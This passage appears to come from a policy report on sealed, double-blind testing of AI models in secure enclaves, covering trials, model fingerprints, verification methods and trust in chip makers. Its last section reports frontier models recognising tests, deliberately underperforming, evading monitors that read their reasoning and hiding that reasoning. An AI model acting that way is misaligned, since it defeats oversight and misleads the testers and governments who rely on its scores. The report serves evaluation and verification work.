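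*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) offers a looser check for servers without enclaves. The server commits to a record of its calculation, then reveals a few randomly chosen entries. This can expose a model that behaves very differently from the declared one, but could miss a subtle change.

The most serious gap is that a company could pass the tests with its second-best model while using its best one, undeclared, internally. No examination of the declared model would reveal this. Inspectors would have to look for the computers that ran the other model, or for employees willing to talk about it.

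The fingerprint can also be too strict. Companies often serve a compressed version of a model to save money, and compression changes the fingerprint. Schnabl and colleagues propose compressing the model inside an enclave, which then certifies that the compressed version came from the original.

Safeguards raise the same problem. If the company trained refusals into the weights, the version it sells will have a different fingerprint from the version without safeguards, which testers usually want. An enclave could in principle run that training too and certify that the sold version was made from the tested one, but for a frontier model this would take far more computing power than any trial so far has used.

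### Trials from 2024 to 2026

OpenMined, a non-profit that writes privacy software, ran the first trial with staff from UK AISI and Anthropic in 2024. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the trial used GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a biology data set in place of real secrets. With everyone on the same call, the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. The computers took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that to move the files, run the test and return the result, and the people spent the rest agreeing on what to run. The outside researcher could see the model's design throughout, which a company would not accept for a model it wanted to keep secret.

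The Cambridge team built its prototype in 2025, running a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1 on Amazon's enclaves, which had no AI chips. The team gave the model 500 prompts from each of three public tests. Running the model in the enclave cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $0.12 on an ordinary AI chip without an enclave. The enclave produced fewer than two tokens a second, so a single hacking attempt of 50 million tokens would take about ten months.

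The team also had to compress the model to fit it into the enclave. The compressed model scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model on the AI chip, probably partly because of the compression. An enclave that is too small can therefore make a model look weaker than it is, as can poor elicitation.

Newer chips have removed most of the speed penalty, and ordinary use of a model in an enclave takes only about 5–7% longer. Inspecting a model's internals while it runs adds a larger delay. Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, did this with GLM-5.1, a Chinese open-weight model with about 744 billion weights, on eight Nvidia H200 chips. It used a tool from UK AISI that copies out the model's internal signals. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) reports that the work took 33–38% longer in the enclave. The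 tool makes the processor send the AI chip many more separate instructions, and the enclave has to encrypt all of them. McCann-Sayles and Verma work for Tinfoil, which supplied the enclave, but their figures include a comparison that traces nearly all the delay to encrypting these extra instructions.

A trial with real secrets on both sides followed in 2026. Google DeepMind announced it on 27 August (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). The trial used Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small closed model well behind the frontier. AVERI, an American AI-auditing institute, tested it with prompts that the benchmark maker MLCommons had held in reserve and never shown to any model. The prompts covered weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other dangers. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate test with its own secret prompts on harmful content in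 Singapore.

OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* states that the testers couldn't see the weights and that Google couldn't see the prompts or the answers. AVERI's staff decrypted and graded the answers, so the testers received more than a score. Trask, Messing and colleagues published no results from either test. The trial therefore shows that the system can run, but not whether it gives the same scores as an ordinary test.

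It also required more trust in Google than the design intends. Google's engineers found it too difficult to rewrite all of the company's secret code, so outsiders could not inspect some of it, a limit AVERI knew about and accepted. Google's own services also signed and verified the report on the enclave's software. An enclave is supposed to protect its users from the company that owns the computers, but here that company was also the model's developer, the one party that must not see the questions. Singapore could reasonably accept this arrangement from Google, but the Chinese government almost certainly would not.

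Legal agreements and code reviews were a bigger obstacle in this trial than computing power. The next obstacle is testing larger models, because the trial used a single AI chip and the largest models need many. The 2024 team warned that the timing of messages between chips could reveal secrets about a model. None of the four trials tested an agent on a long task, such as a simulated network attack, which is the kind of test governments most want. CAISI's parent body, NIST, has its own project with OpenMined and plans to use the findings in voluntary standards.

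### What the studies of verification consider ready

An enclave lets states check a narrow question about a declared model. Researchers have also studied how states could verify a whole agreement. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) grouped ten methods by how much help they need from the other state: some need none, some need its permission, and some depend on rules for advanced chips. Later that year, Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judged that many of the ideal tools were not yet technically feasible, but that inspectors in data centres could often take their place.

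Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 experts and gave a fuller account of what is ready. They divide the problem into checking that states' declarations are true and comply with the rules, and checking that states have left nothing out. They propose six largely independent ways of doing both:

| Method | How ready it is |
|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | In use, but probably open to attack by a determined state |
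| Devices that read traffic between chips | Need design work, and the best versions need new hardware |
| Sensors, such as power meters | Could fit existing chips, but the analysis has unsolved problems |
| Protection and rewards for whistleblowers | Ready, with uncertain results |
| Interviews with staff | Close to ready, with uncertain results |
| Spying | In use already, with uncertain results |

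Whistleblowers are the most promising method that states could use soon, because building a frontier model still takes many people. Google named 712 "core contributors" to its first Gemini models. A company that hid a model would have to keep many of its engineers quiet, though this safeguard will weaken as AI takes over more of their work.

The technical methods would take much longer, probably years. Baker and colleagues want researchers to build and test them, then have the world's best hackers attack them, before mass production begins. If chips already in use proved insecure, replacing four million of them at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Close monitoring could also require millions of sensors. The work began with very little money; one group of devices received $4.1 million in research grants in 2024.

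Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) examined several possible agreements in *Verification for International AI Governance*. Their assumptions about both the technology and the politics were deliberately pessimistic, according to a summary of the same name by IAPS, a think tank that contributed to the study. This makes sense when planning for rivals, since a system that works only between friends would add little to what allies already have. Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that new tools could make AI rules credible without forcing states or companies to expose their secrets. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) reviews the International Atomic Energy Agency's methods one by one for lessons that might apply to AI.

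An agreement on testing alone would need only part of this system. Two governments could learn how one declared model scored without using power meters or spies. They would need the full system only to enforce a limit on every model a country has.

### Chips from a few American firms

All four trials relied on American hardware. A Chinese official would want to know whether the US government could order Nvidia, Intel or AMD to hand over the keys an enclave depends on. Huawei has developed or announced similar features for its own chips, but an American company would have the same doubts about those. Baker and colleagues count untrusted suppliers among the severe problems of any US–China arrangement.

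Ordinary flaws are also a worry. Intel counted 55 weaknesses discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's security technologies of this kind. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports 28 problems in the enclaves behind WhatsApp's AI features, eight of them serious enough that an attacker might have got past the privacy protections. The auditors found these problems in time for the company to fix them, but an intelligence service that found one would keep it secret, and might wait to use it until a rival's best model was in the enclave.

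Governments could reduce the risk by running each model on chips from the developer's country. OpenAI's weights would stay on American chips and Z.ai's on Chinese ones, so neither company would have to trust the other country's hardware with its weights. The visiting testers would bear the remaining risk, because a rigged chip could record their questions or report a false score. They could limit the damage from a leak by using questions they are willing to have exposed.

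Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on several makes of chip, so that someone would have to rig all of them to get a false score accepted. However, each added make increases the risk of a leak, because one flawed chip would be enough to expose the weights.

The neutral facility avoids this trade-off. The testers bring chips they trust, and the developer doesn't have to trust them as long as its own guards control everything that leaves the building. The developer might have to adapt its software to unfamiliar chips, and Chinese testers who wanted Nvidia's H200 would need an American export licence. But both governments understand how to guard a building, which makes this the most plausible way for rivals to test a closed model.

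### Models that recognise a test

Even a perfect enclave would give a misleading score if the model recognised the test and performed below its ability. In May 2026 UK AISI judged that existing methods of overseeing AI largely worked, but identified more than twenty ways they could deteriorate. It noted that frontier models were already getting better at recognising tests.

Later evidence is more worrying. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026), found that the model showed more signs of recognizing when it was being tested and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. UK AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows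 when asked to.

This affects every kind of test, but releasing only a score makes it worse, because the testers can't check the logs. A sealed test would also suit a government that had encouraged its companies to train models to do badly on foreign tests.

One option is for an AI agent to read the logs inside the enclave. Baker and colleagues suggest AI agents as inspectors because the operators could wipe an agent's memory afterwards, which they can't do with a person. But Baker and colleagues are unsure when such agents will be reliable enough, and the AI judges in the International Network's tests often disagreed with people. Human inspectors could instead read a random sample of the logs too small to be much use for distillation.

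Testers can examine a model's internal signals as well as its answers. Pour Demain's trial showed that they could record these signals from a large model without taking its weights. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a standard connection for this purpose, with controls on how much information leaves the enclave. The signals might show that a model has an ability it isn't using, although researchers are still working out how to read them. In December 2025, UK AISI compared ten methods for detecting deliberate underperformance.

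Secret questions help a little, because a model can't recognise a question from its training if no model has ever been shown that question. It may still detect that a task looks artificial. Testers could make that harder by using tasks from ordinary work, such as real programming jobs with the names changed.

The fingerprint lets testers check later whether a model is the one they tested. Suppose a model scores 57% in the sealed test and later breaks into a network that a model with that score should not have been able to enter. If its fingerprint matches, the company can't blame a different version. The testers would have to find out whether the model had better tools during the attack or had deliberately underperformed on the test. Until they knew, other governments would have good reason to doubt every low score from the same test.
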